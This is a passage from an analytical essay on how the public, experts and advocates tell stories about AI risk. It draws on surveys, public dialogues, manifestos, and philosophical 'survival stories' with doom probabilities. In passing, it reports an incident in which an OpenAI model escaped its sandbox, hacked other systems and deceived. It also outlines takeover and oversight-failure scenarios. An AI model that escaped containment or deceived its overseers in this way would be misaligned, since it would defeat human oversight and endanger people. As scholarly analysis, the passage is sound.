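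The Brazilian result is the best evidence that the design doesn't determine the outcome, provided that the groups there saw comparable material. A forum that DEEPEN's Coimbra team held in March 2009 is evidence against this. Participants made recommendations instead of giving performances, and the recommendations were not tragic. They included websites on the progress of research, lessons about nanotechnology in schools, certification of products and a stronger European observatory. One recommendation, to explain the technology "in such a way that citizens do not create resistance", could equally have been made by the industry. DEEPEN planned its forums as meetings of citizens with experts, stakeholders and decision-makers, so the difference may come from who took part. It may also come from the task, since people who have to advise a regulator have little reason to tell the story of Pandora's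 box.

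## Stories about AI in fiction and in the public's own words

AI's promoters make promises at least as tempting as nanotechnology's, and novelists and film-makers have already imagined how the promises about AI could go wrong. People asked for an opinion on AI can therefore draw on stories about AI itself instead of adapting an older one such as Pandora's box. Stories about AI are easier to recognise in what people say, but it is still hard to show that people got their opinions from them.

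### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, looked for patterns in what people have imagined about AI. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. Their references include the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic with a bronze giant that throws boulders at invaders, the films *Her* and *WALL·E*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books and the Unabomber's manifesto. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

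- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI could help people live much longer, but in the process they might lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI could free people from work, or make them redundant.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI could satisfy people's desires, including the desire for company, until they had no more use for one another.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI could give people power over others and then turn against them.

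Each hope differs from its paired fear in whether people control the machines. Dihal explains in a Cambridge lecture that machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil these hopes, and that the same qualities would let them choose not to. This explanation fits the last pair best, since a weapon clever enough to win a war on its own might also decide whom to fight. It fits the second pair less well, because a machine that did everyone's work and never disobeyed would still leave people without jobs.

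The scheme contains two plots. In one, people get what they asked for and regret it, as in "Be careful what you wish for". In the other, the servant rebels. The difference matters for policy because a reliable off switch would help against a rebellion but wouldn't restore lost jobs.

The survey covers three hundred works, a small part of what people have written and filmed about intelligent machines. It is therefore better evidence of the range of hopes and fears than of how common each one is.

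### The AI narratives project

Cave and Dihal's centre also ran a project on AI narratives with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) summarises the project's four workshops, held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, anthropologists, journalists and policymakers. The workshops covered the history of AI stories, lessons from earlier technologies, the role of the arts and media, and how communicators might talk about AI differently.

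The oldest example of AI in fiction is in the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden servants with minds and voices. Medieval Europeans told stories about scholars such as Roger Bacon, who had supposedly made a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories ended badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters. One speaker analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI.

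The participants complained that AI in popular stories usually has a human body, and that the stories tend towards utopia or disaster. Some of the reasons they gave have little to do with AI. Film-makers need bodies on screen, and human roles suit human actors. A world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which is partly why there are so many *Terminator* films. If these explanations are right, the number of killer robots in films is a poor measure of how much the public fears them.

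To compare AI with earlier technologies, the project invited scientists and others who had played leading parts in the arguments over nuclear energy, GM crops and climate change. Promises about nuclear power had raised expectations that engineers couldn't meet, but some participants thought fear had helped by encouraging the industry to build safety into its culture. Arguments about GM crops had become arguments about corporations, globalisation and the legacy of colonialism. The Royal Society expects the debate about AI to widen in the same way, since people again hope for great social benefits and fear that a few companies will control them. Climate scientists had found that "uncertainty" meant different things to different audiences, and that people felt powerless when a problem stretched over decades.

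These are the recollections of individuals, as the Royal Society acknowledges, and they don't isolate the effect of stories. Nuclear power had serious accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which would probably have worried people even without a narrative.

The project mainly warns that stories about AI distort expectations. It argues that utopian stories encourage researchers to promise too much, and that the public loses confidence in the field when the results disappoint. It also argues that frightening stories distract people from existing problems, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, and lead governments to regulate the wrong things. Funders may also give too much money to whatever is prominent in the stories. All of this is plausible, but the workshops did not measure any of it.

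*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that members of the public named a wide range of risks across different uses of AI, which doesn't suggest that they are preoccupied with robots and overlook ordinary problems. They were less aware of harms in how companies develop the systems.

Calling a fear "false" also requires a forecast. In 2018 the Royal Society thought that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. By August 2026 the consultancy Engagious was testing messages on Americans that included a real incident. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident is far less extreme than *The Terminator*, but anyone who had dismissed all talk of escaping machines as a distraction would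 have had to reconsider.

### What a British sample made of the eight hopes and fears

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel about the eight hopes and fears, and weighted the answers to represent the United Kingdom. The 85% who had heard of AI described it as they would to a friend. They then read a short definition and saw eight one-sentence statements in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears. The table shows the percentage who had heard each idea before, and how they rated it on two ten-point scales. Scores of 8 to 10 count as "excited" or "likely", and scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely".

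| Hope or fear | Heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 | 28 |
| Inhumanity | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 | 30 |
| Ease | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 | 5 |
| Obsolescence | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 | 12 |
| Gratification | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Alienation | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 | 25 |
| Dominance | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 | 7 |
| Uprising | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 | 16 |

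Only two of the four hopes excited more people than they worried. The statement for gratification described AI as "the perfect friend", yet nearly three times as many respondents disliked it as liked it. Cave and colleagues take this as support for pairing each hope with a fear. They suggest that people see the same scenario behind both, whichever one the researcher shows them. They also point out that people had heard of the two sides about equally often, which is true of ease and obsolescence but less so of dominance and uprising. Their conclusion goes too far when it mentions a majority who see downsides even in utopian portrayals, because only 30% and 34% of respondents were concerned about the two unpopular hopes.

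For the uprising, respondents read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". This doesn't mention rebellion, and someone could find it likely just because computers can beat people at chess. The 30% who thought it likely therefore can't all be assumed to have expected a robot revolt, and only about a fifth of respondents thought it would affect them personally in their lifetime. The obsolescence statement combined jobs with relationships and socialising, which the researchers admit was an oversight. The statements also have no villain and hardly any plot, so the survey measured reactions to possible futures more than reactions to stories.

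When asked to describe AI in their own words, 42% of the 622 people who replied mentioned computers doing things like learning or making decisions, but 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, although they were only asked to explain the term, and 36 of them wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and many gave reasons. Some thought they were too old. Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, or that nobody wanted their opinion. "When have scientists (and computer technicians) ever listened to the public?" one person wrote. This sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight ideas people had heard. If stories about AI were causing it, people who had heard the most frightening ones should have felt more powerless.

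### Twenty metaphors from the United States

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to supply their own metaphors for AI. They recruited 12,933 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months. Participants completed the phrase "AI is like", then answered questions about whether they trusted AI and would use it. The researchers excluded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's and kept 11,790 metaphors.

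Software grouped the metaphors by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers discussed and merged into 20 "dominant metaphors". The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each). About 4% of the metaphors described AI as something magical, such as a genie, 1% as a god, and 0.5% (57 people) as a thief.

Few of these metaphors are about catastrophe, partly because respondents were asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works". Someone who expects AI to end civilisation could sincerely answer that it works like a search engine. A metaphor also leaves out most of a story, so the researchers had to infer attitudes from very little text.

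To measure how human AI seemed in each metaphor, they used a language model that predicts missing words. Given "AI is a teacher", it estimates how likely the sentence would be to begin with "he" or "she" instead of "it":

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

A score above zero counts as human-like. To measure warmth, the researchers represented words as lists of numbers that capture their meaning. They subtracted the average for cold words from the average for warm words to get a direction from cold to warm, then calculated how closely each metaphor aligned with that direction. They measured competence the same way.

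Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The warmth scores deserve some caution, since "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" were both scored as warm. Such errors matter less for the trend than for any single answer, if they were about equally common every month.

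Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The choice of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show what causes what. For example, someone might choose "thief" because they already distrust AI companies.

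The British respondents in 2019 were judging possible futures, while many of the Americans in 2024 were describing a product they had used, so the two sets of answers don't establish that the British were frightened of AI and the Americans had warmed to it. Unlike nanotechnology, present-day AI is something people know from experience, and they need stories mainly for what might come later.

### Public dialogues in 2025 and 2026

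Most of the recent public dialogues are about current AI. ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, asked Cambridgeshire residents about AI in local government. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026) was about AI trained on sensitive data, but its participants kept bringing up ChatGPT. DARE UK thinks this was probably because of media coverage, though participants may also have preferred to discuss the AI they knew.

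Other organisers have asked about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford FSI describes a deliberative forum in November 2025 with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a separate exercise with more than a thousand people, found that AI was already part of daily life but that people were cautious about letting it act independently. This caution is about control, as are many of the films, but people can be cautious about agents without having any opinion on human extinction.

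The phrase "loss of control" is just as ambiguous. YouGov used an AI interviewer to collect British views, and one man worried that criminals could imitate a child's voice to frighten a parent. He added that he was "also concerned about the potential loss of control". He may have meant that makers could lose control of their machines, or that society couldn't keep up with fraud. A researcher who searched transcripts for the phrase would count him as telling the loss-of-control storyline either way.

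The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, found a distrust of institutions much closer to that of the nanotechnology groups. Its participants had little confidence in the direction of AI policy and argued forcefully that policymakers should seek the public's consent. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) combines a survey of 2,911 British adults with five focus groups, and argues that dividing the public into the excited and the afraid is too crude.

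Engagious, which dealt with catastrophe directly, reports that one "compelling narrative" in favour of safety rules worked with men and women of both ideologies. The narrative begins with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and moves on to the escaped OpenAI model. It then describes people using AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others, and AI itself as a threat. It ends with government measures, including a "kill switch". In effect, this gives the balanced storyline the plot it usually lacks, by presenting current harms as the early stages of a larger disaster. Because the consultants wrote the plot, its success shows that people will accept such a story when they hear it, but is little evidence of what they would have said on their own.

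None of these projects repeats Macnaghten's design with AI.

### Coding three remarks about AI

No published study appears to have used the five nanotechnology narratives to code what the public says about AI. The example below illustrates how researchers could do so, but its three remarks are too few to show how common any of the narratives is.

A respondent in *Scary Robots* wrote that ordinary people couldn't influence AI because "that shit's out of the bottle now". This fits the storyline "Opening Pandora's box" well, since something has escaped and nobody can put it back. A bottle suggests a genie, but the respondent doesn't mention a wish, so "Be careful what you wish for" fits less well. Cave and colleagues used the same answer as an example of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops regardless of what people do. Both labels are reasonable, since "Opening Pandora's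 box" describes the plot and technological determinism describes the belief behind it.

Another respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" This is an almost pure example of "Kept in the dark". But respondents were answering a question about why they felt unable to influence AI, which made this story a likely answer. The same words would be stronger evidence if they had come up in a conversation about something else.

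The third remark comes from a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо* ("Most Americans think AI is developing too fast"), a Bulgarian news report of October 2026 on an American poll, quotes him in translation. He worried most about job losses, including his own, and could picture a column of driverless trucks running day and night along the interstate. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which, as he remembered it, robots came back and wiped out humanity, and said people make the connection immediately. He added that he had no real control over what was happening.

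His fear for his job is close to "The rich get richer", although he doesn't say who would profit from the driverless trucks. But in survey results that Simperl (2026) presented at a conference, majorities of the public, students, workers and even employers expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. The driver's lack of control resembles "Kept in the dark".

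The robots are harder to place among the five stories. The nearest is "Opening Pandora's box", but the harms in the box have no purpose, and they don't pick a target or resist attempts to stop them. Even Neil's nanotechnology, which would get "out of the cage" and adapt, was more like a weed than an enemy. In *The Terminator*, the machines want people dead, so the technology itself is the villain. Cave and Dihal's "uprising" covers this, and a coding scheme for AI would need a similar story about a machine with aims of its own. That story would also have a different moral. Pandora should have left the lid shut, but the makers of such a machine might still be safe if they could give it the right aims or switch it off.

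Coders would then need a rule to distinguish this story from "Be careful what you wish for", in which a machine does exactly what its makers asked and the result is terrible because they asked for the wrong thing. In this story, the machine has aims of its own and pursues something they never asked for. Many people who say that AI will "take over" don't specify which they mean, so a careful coder would have to leave those remarks unclassified.

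The scheme would also need the hopeful story that the five narratives lack. For example, one of Cheng and colleagues' participants compared AI to a fairy godmother who is "there to help you with whatever you need". Their data is published, so two teams could code the longer answers independently and see how often they agree. Short answers such as "a calculator" would not be useful for this.

### Stories from outside the English-speaking West

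The four pairs of hopes and fears describe English-language Western stories, and the Royal Society's project also focused on these. The Leverhulme Centre began a second project, Global AI Narratives, to find out whether people in other regions tell different stories. Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a book on how people around the world see intelligent machines.

The project's best-known contrast is with Japan. According to the Royal Society, Japanese fiction also gives AI a body but presents it more often as a friend or a tool than as a slave or servant. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astroboy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. The British usually illustrate intelligent machines with the Terminator, while the Japanese use Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

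Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea feel much more positive about AI as a friend than people in Britain. Growing up with stories like *Doraemon* could explain some of this. But stories about friendly robots might be popular in Japan because people there already like robots, and the countries differ in many other ways. It is also hard to describe a national culture from a few famous characters, and Japanese audiences can also watch *The Terminator*. A similar problem arises with the Brazilian nanotechnology groups, who didn't share the Europeans' pessimism.

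### Whether fiction formed the views

Writers on AI often treat the influence of stories as settled. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) states that narratives about AI shape "the very discourse space itself", but it criticises the narratives and doesn't test their effects. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most AI stories are by and for young white men, and that this directly influences AI researchers. The Royal Society's report, to which Singler contributed, was more cautious. It mentioned qualitative research suggesting such an influence, and listed a large survey of science fiction's influence on researchers as future work.

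The claim that fiction helps people communicate is easier to defend. Qubit's Hungarian essay *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* ("We have ready-made stories about AI catastrophe, but struggle to imagine a good future", 2026) argues that a passing reference to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* can bring an entire disaster to mind. The truck driver used the film this way to describe the end of humanity in a sentence, but he was already worried about his job and might have been just as worried if he had never seen the film.

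*Scary Robots* offers some mixed evidence about whether fiction influences how people see AI. Only 14 of the 622 people who described AI mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. This proves little by itself, because people don't always remember where they got an idea. A quarter of the 622 mentioned robots, which is better evidence of influence because AI usually has a body in films and often has none in reality.

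Other results are hard to explain by exposure alone. Fewer people in the lower socioeconomic group than in the higher group had heard of the uprising idea (39% against 47%). This surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with the Terminator. 42% of people thought it likely that AI would strengthen military power, although only 30% had heard the idea before. At least some of them must have worked it out themselves or forgotten hearing it.

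Even when two groups favour the same image, they may not share an attitude. In the American study, women and non-binary people were more likely than men to compare AI to a genie, and they trusted AI less. Non-white participants were also more likely than white participants to choose a genie, but they trusted AI more. These are averages for whole groups, so they don't show how much the people who chose the genie trusted AI. But a genie can grant a wish or ruin the person who makes it, so a researcher who records only the word "genie" can't tell which the speaker expects.

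## The storylines in what AI experts and advocates publish

People who research AI risk or campaign about it usually write out the whole story, including whom they blame, who they think will suffer and what governments or companies ought to do. An analyst has to guess these parts when someone just calls AI a genie. Analysts can read only a few of the researchers' and campaigners' texts closely, so they have to choose which ones.

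### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent each of their three groups. For the existential-risk proponents, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they call the largest and most established organisation in that group. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents them. For the critical scholars, they chose the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022.

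For each text, the researchers asked what the future society would look like, who would win and lose in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired future | Humanity survives, with a global "off switch" for dangerous AI | Endless growth and abundance, perhaps among the stars | Technology serves marginalised communities, who can also refuse it |
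| What is wrong now | AI laboratories race and don't take the danger seriously | Regulators and pessimists hold back the people who build things | Elites and markets decide what researchers work on |
| View of science | Capable of great progress, but AI could take it over | The answer to every material problem | Political, never neutral, and sometimes better left undone |
| Who can act | Governments, together and soon | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities and grassroots movements |

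Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three camps present the future as settled unless people adopt the camp's remedy. MIRI expects extinction without worldwide restraint, DAIR expects deeper inequality without resistance from below, and Andreessen expects prosperity as long as nobody obstructs the market. The researchers call this determinism and argue that it crowds out more modest policies that officials could adjust as they see results.

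"Determinism" seems the wrong word for at least MIRI and DAIR. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and MIRI wouldn't ask governments for an off switch if it thought they couldn't build one. The comparison does show that each text allows for only one kind of remedy. That is a weakness in a guide to policy, but one of the remedies may still be right.

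The texts also have different subjects, since MIRI's is about a danger and DAIR's is largely about how an institute should conduct research, for example by paying the people who take part. None of the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote from DAIR mentions extinction, so their statement that DAIR criticises MIRI's "existential panic" needs other evidence. Another problem is that DAIR's text is three years older than MIRI's, and AI changed a great deal in between.

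People write manifestos to set their position sharply apart from others, so manifestos are useful for finding a complete plot but are poor evidence of what most members of a camp believe. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot. They cite a study with a much broader base by Bakiner (2023), who read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different kinds of organisation framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways.

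They also look for determinism in policy. The AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 US executive order applied extra rules above $10^{26}$ computing operations, which in their view equates scale with danger. But they admit they can't say whether such ideas reached policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. Officials also had their own reason to like fixed categories and thresholds, which are easier to enforce than a vague duty to be careful.

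### The strongest case for each storyline

A year before Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper, Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues published a similar typology in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with a fourth narrative. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from one co-author's university, the four narratives were existential risk, "effective accelerationist", real and immediate risks to society, and balanced risks. These are, in order, the loss-of-control, acceleration, present-harm and balanced storylines.

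In MIRI's version of the loss-of-control storyline, disaster doesn't require malice. AI companies want systems that pursue goals, because such systems are worth a lot of money, and competition makes the companies hurry. Eventually one of them builds a superintelligence, a system more capable than any human, whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. It doesn't particularly dislike people, but it can probably solve its problems more efficiently without them, so it wipes them out, including its makers, either on purpose or "as a side-effect of other operations". MIRI concludes that governments must halt development or severely restrict it while they still can.

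This case is persuasive largely because its early steps are ordinary. Companies want systems that get things done, and they compete. The most contested step goes from unintended goals to goals that leave no room for people. A reader who rejects that step but accepts the rest would still expect a powerful system to do things nobody asked for.

Andreessen starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth", and he thinks only technology can keep growth going without limit. In his account, markets spread the benefits because they are how people take care of "people we don't know", and AI speeds up everything else because it multiplies human intelligence. On this view, the victims are those who will stay poor or ill for longer if AI arrives late, the culprits are regulators and pessimists, and the remedy is to let entrepreneurs build.

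Accelerationists' best argument is that the harm from delay is easy to overlook, since nobody counts a patient who died a year before a cure arrived as a victim of regulation. Andreessen goes much further and claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. Technology has often solved such problems, but it couldn't reverse human extinction because nobody would be left to use it.

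In the present-harm storyline, companies build systems for profit and sell them to employers, police forces and governments, and people with little power suffer the resulting surveillance, bias and exploitation. DAIR wants research to follow "community needs, not … market demands", and wants the people affected to be able to say no. In this storyline, talk of extinction makes matters worse because it helps the companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects the reasons critics gave at the time. They said such talk advertised the technology as powerful and let companies tell regulators, in effect, "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". They also said it let companies call for rules about future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance.

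Some critics want people to stop discussing existential risk from AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

The present-harm case has the best evidence, because its victims already exist and its remedies don't depend on a forecast. Its argument about company motives is weaker. A tobacco firm and a doctor can both say that vaping is dangerous, and the firm's interest in saying so doesn't settle whether it's true. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the further claim that catastrophe stories distract the public.

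People who tell the balanced storyline want one system of governance for both kinds of risk. They argue that a government needn't choose between them, because many of the same measures (tests before release, reports of incidents, access for outside researchers) would help with both biased and dangerous systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an institution that roughly fits this storyline, Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies loss of control as well as misuse and bias. The storyline is less useful when budgets are tight and someone has to decide which risk to study first.

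*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights gradually accumulate until society collapses. In a related scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines outperform them in each. Both scenarios combine the harms of the present-harm storyline with the ending of the loss-of-control storyline, without requiring machines to rebel. A coder who had to assign either scenario to only one of these storylines would therefore misclassify it.

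Jedlička objects that these scenarios "depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". In both, every feedback loop makes things worse, and nobody goes on strike, votes out a government or bans anything. He thinks people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI might cause the most serious disruption, and compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail make it fail. But if enough people believe a story about gradual decline, they may also act to prevent it, and the story will then look wrong because people acted on it.

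Gilardi and colleagues found a surge in news articles about AI in 2023, driven mainly by generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). About 46% of the articles on generative AI were negative, and positive coverage declined. These figures measure the volume and tone of coverage, but they don't show how common each storyline is, because an article about deepfakes and an article about extinction would both count as negative.

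*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) comes closer to counting storylines. It classifies the risks in news from 27 countries, none of them in Latin America. Risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and content safety. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of environmental ones. This still isn't quite a count of storylines, because a journalist may mention extinction only to dismiss it.

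### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

The loss-of-control storyline also appears in academic journals, in more sober language. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed this literature to find out what its writers take for granted.

On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched two databases of peer-reviewed research, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. They found 159 papers in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, then dropped another 29 after reading the papers in full. At least two of the researchers read each of the final 81.

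They asked how the papers define AI and estimate when a loss of control might happen, and which economic, political and material conditions the papers discuss.

Many papers define AI by comparison with people. They cite the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human, or victories at chess and other games, and treat progress as a contest that humans are losing. Bareis and colleagues object that success at games and benchmarks is weak evidence of general ability. Many of the papers also link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. One suggests that an AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Papers that make this link tend to switch from AI to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which they rarely define well.

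The papers contain many numerical forecasts about timing. Several cite a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Turchin puts the chance of AGI "within the next few years" at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the writers seem objective, and turn them from authors into "experts" whose forecasts seem to require action. They also criticise the idea of a sudden "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, because it suggests that people have only a brief chance to act.

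The researchers' most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers discusses who owns the computers, where the chips and money come from, or how politics might intervene. In most of them, AI simply grows more capable on its own. The exceptions include Thorstad, who argues that progress will run into physical limits and diminishing returns, and Leggett, who argues that the corporate market is already an uncontrolled superintelligence.

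Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with those of the present. This goes beyond their evidence. They show that most of the papers don't discuss chips or politics, which weakens the papers' arguments but doesn't make their conclusions false. Discussing these subjects could even strengthen the arguments. Competition between companies and between states is a political condition, and it is one of the main reasons MIRI gives for expecting disaster.

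Their criticism of machine consciousness also applies to only some of the papers. MIRI's storyline requires a system that pursues goals effectively, whether or not it is conscious. Dung's definition, which they quote, requires only that AI surpass people in strategically important fields such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

It is hard to say how common each of these faults is, because the researchers write of "many" papers, "a considerable proportion" and "a small number" without giving counts. They acknowledge that the two databases don't cover all scientific views, and suggest that critics tend to publish elsewhere. MIRI and many other advocates also make their best-known arguments elsewhere, in books and online essays, so the review doesn't test the storyline in its most influential form.

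Since the search, some of the evidence has moved against the sceptics. Thorstad's argument relied on slowing growth in hardware and research productivity. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, states that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei sells such models and isn't a neutral witness, and writing code isn't an intelligence explosion. Still, anyone repeating Thorstad's argument today would have to address this claim.

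Bareis and colleagues also write that Andreessen's ties to US Vice President JD Vance, and those of fellow investor Peter Thiel, helped to move "the AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev instead treat Andreessen as the model opponent of that agenda, and quote him dismissing people who worry about AI as "Luddites". The quotations support Oldenburg and Papyshev. Bareis and colleagues may mean that the agenda's supporters and opponents both exaggerate what AI will do, and both do believe it will be enormously powerful. But the two camps want opposite policies, so grouping them together is of little use for predicting what either will support.

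Neither team is neutral, since Oldenburg and Papyshev argue for pragmatic governance and Bareis and colleagues want attention to shift to the present. That needn't disqualify them, but both teams read their texts knowing which conclusions they found unhelpful. Having two people read each paper guards against carelessness more than against a view that all three readers share. Including a reader who finds the loss-of-control storyline convincing would help.

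### From stories to premises

Writers in several camps treat "story" as a criticism. Andreessen compares his opponents' fears to *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, and *Nature*'s editors complained about narratives. Calling a claim a story doesn't refute it, because a plot is a series of causes and effects, each of which may or may not happen.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take this seriously. They reduce the loss-of-control storyline to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one of the premises has to be false. The three philosophers then turn the usual question round and ask how that could come about. They describe four "survival stories", each with a difficulty of its own:

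- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds such a system. The difficulty is that AI has improved quickly and attracts enormous amounts of money and talent. Millions of systems of merely human ability might also be dangerous.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Everyone would have to agree and keep to the agreement, although each party would gain by breaking it.
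- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist but have goals that lead them to leave people alone. The philosophers expect conflict even so, because resources are scarce and people will try to control the machines.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them. Inspectors make mistakes and off switches fail, and over thousands of years small risks add up.

"Destroy" includes the near-extinction of humanity and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include mere political control by AI. The four stories cover a few thousand years, which makes them all harder to believe than if they covered only the next twenty years.

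The philosophers compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, since humanity survives if any one of them stops the danger. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances that each story comes true, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

Someone who gives each story an even chance arrives at a risk of 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% arrives at about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% arrives at 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is overconfident and that reasonable estimates put the risk at 5% or more. To stay below 5%, a person who sees an 80% chance of a plateau must also see a more than 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work if no plateau occurs.

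Some of the paper's arithmetic is wrong. For a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, it puts the risk at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%. It also says that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, when it is only about three times as high. The 6,561 figure is how many times higher the pessimist's chance of destruction is than the optimist's.

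A more serious problem is that the result depends on how many stories the philosophers list. Adding a fifth story with an even chance lowers the 6.25% to about 3.1%, which is below their threshold. They allow for "other survival stories" but leave the calculation to the reader. Bareis and colleagues would probably call the whole exercise false precision, and they'd have a point about the final percentages. Goldstein had already co-written one of the papers whose estimates they criticise.

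The premises of a survival story are more useful than the percentages because researchers can check the premises now. They can study whether capabilities are levelling off, whether governments keep to agreements about AI, and how often monitors catch a system that misbehaves. The findings can make the story more or less believable, though they can't show what will happen over thousands of years. A comparison such as "AI is Frankenstein's monster" is difficult to check in this way.

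The survival stories also help to identify the unstated assumptions in the other storylines. A critic who thinks superintelligence is hype relies on a technical plateau. Andreessen expects AI to become extremely powerful and opposes a ban, so he needs alignment or oversight to succeed. The passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote don't explain why either would. MIRI wants a cultural plateau. People who agree about the danger can also want different things, depending on which survival story they have most faith in. For example, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that someone who hopes for a ban should worry that good safety work will prevent the smaller accidents that might persuade governments to impose one. They don't say that anyone should let such accidents happen.

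Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, though this reflects their choice of starting point more than a finding. Sceptics have long argued that a forecast of doom needs every one of its steps to be true, and Cappelen and colleagues reply that a forecast of survival needs something to go right. Both are correct, and which forecast sounds more demanding depends largely on whether the writer splits doom or survival into parts.

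### Pacing the frontier

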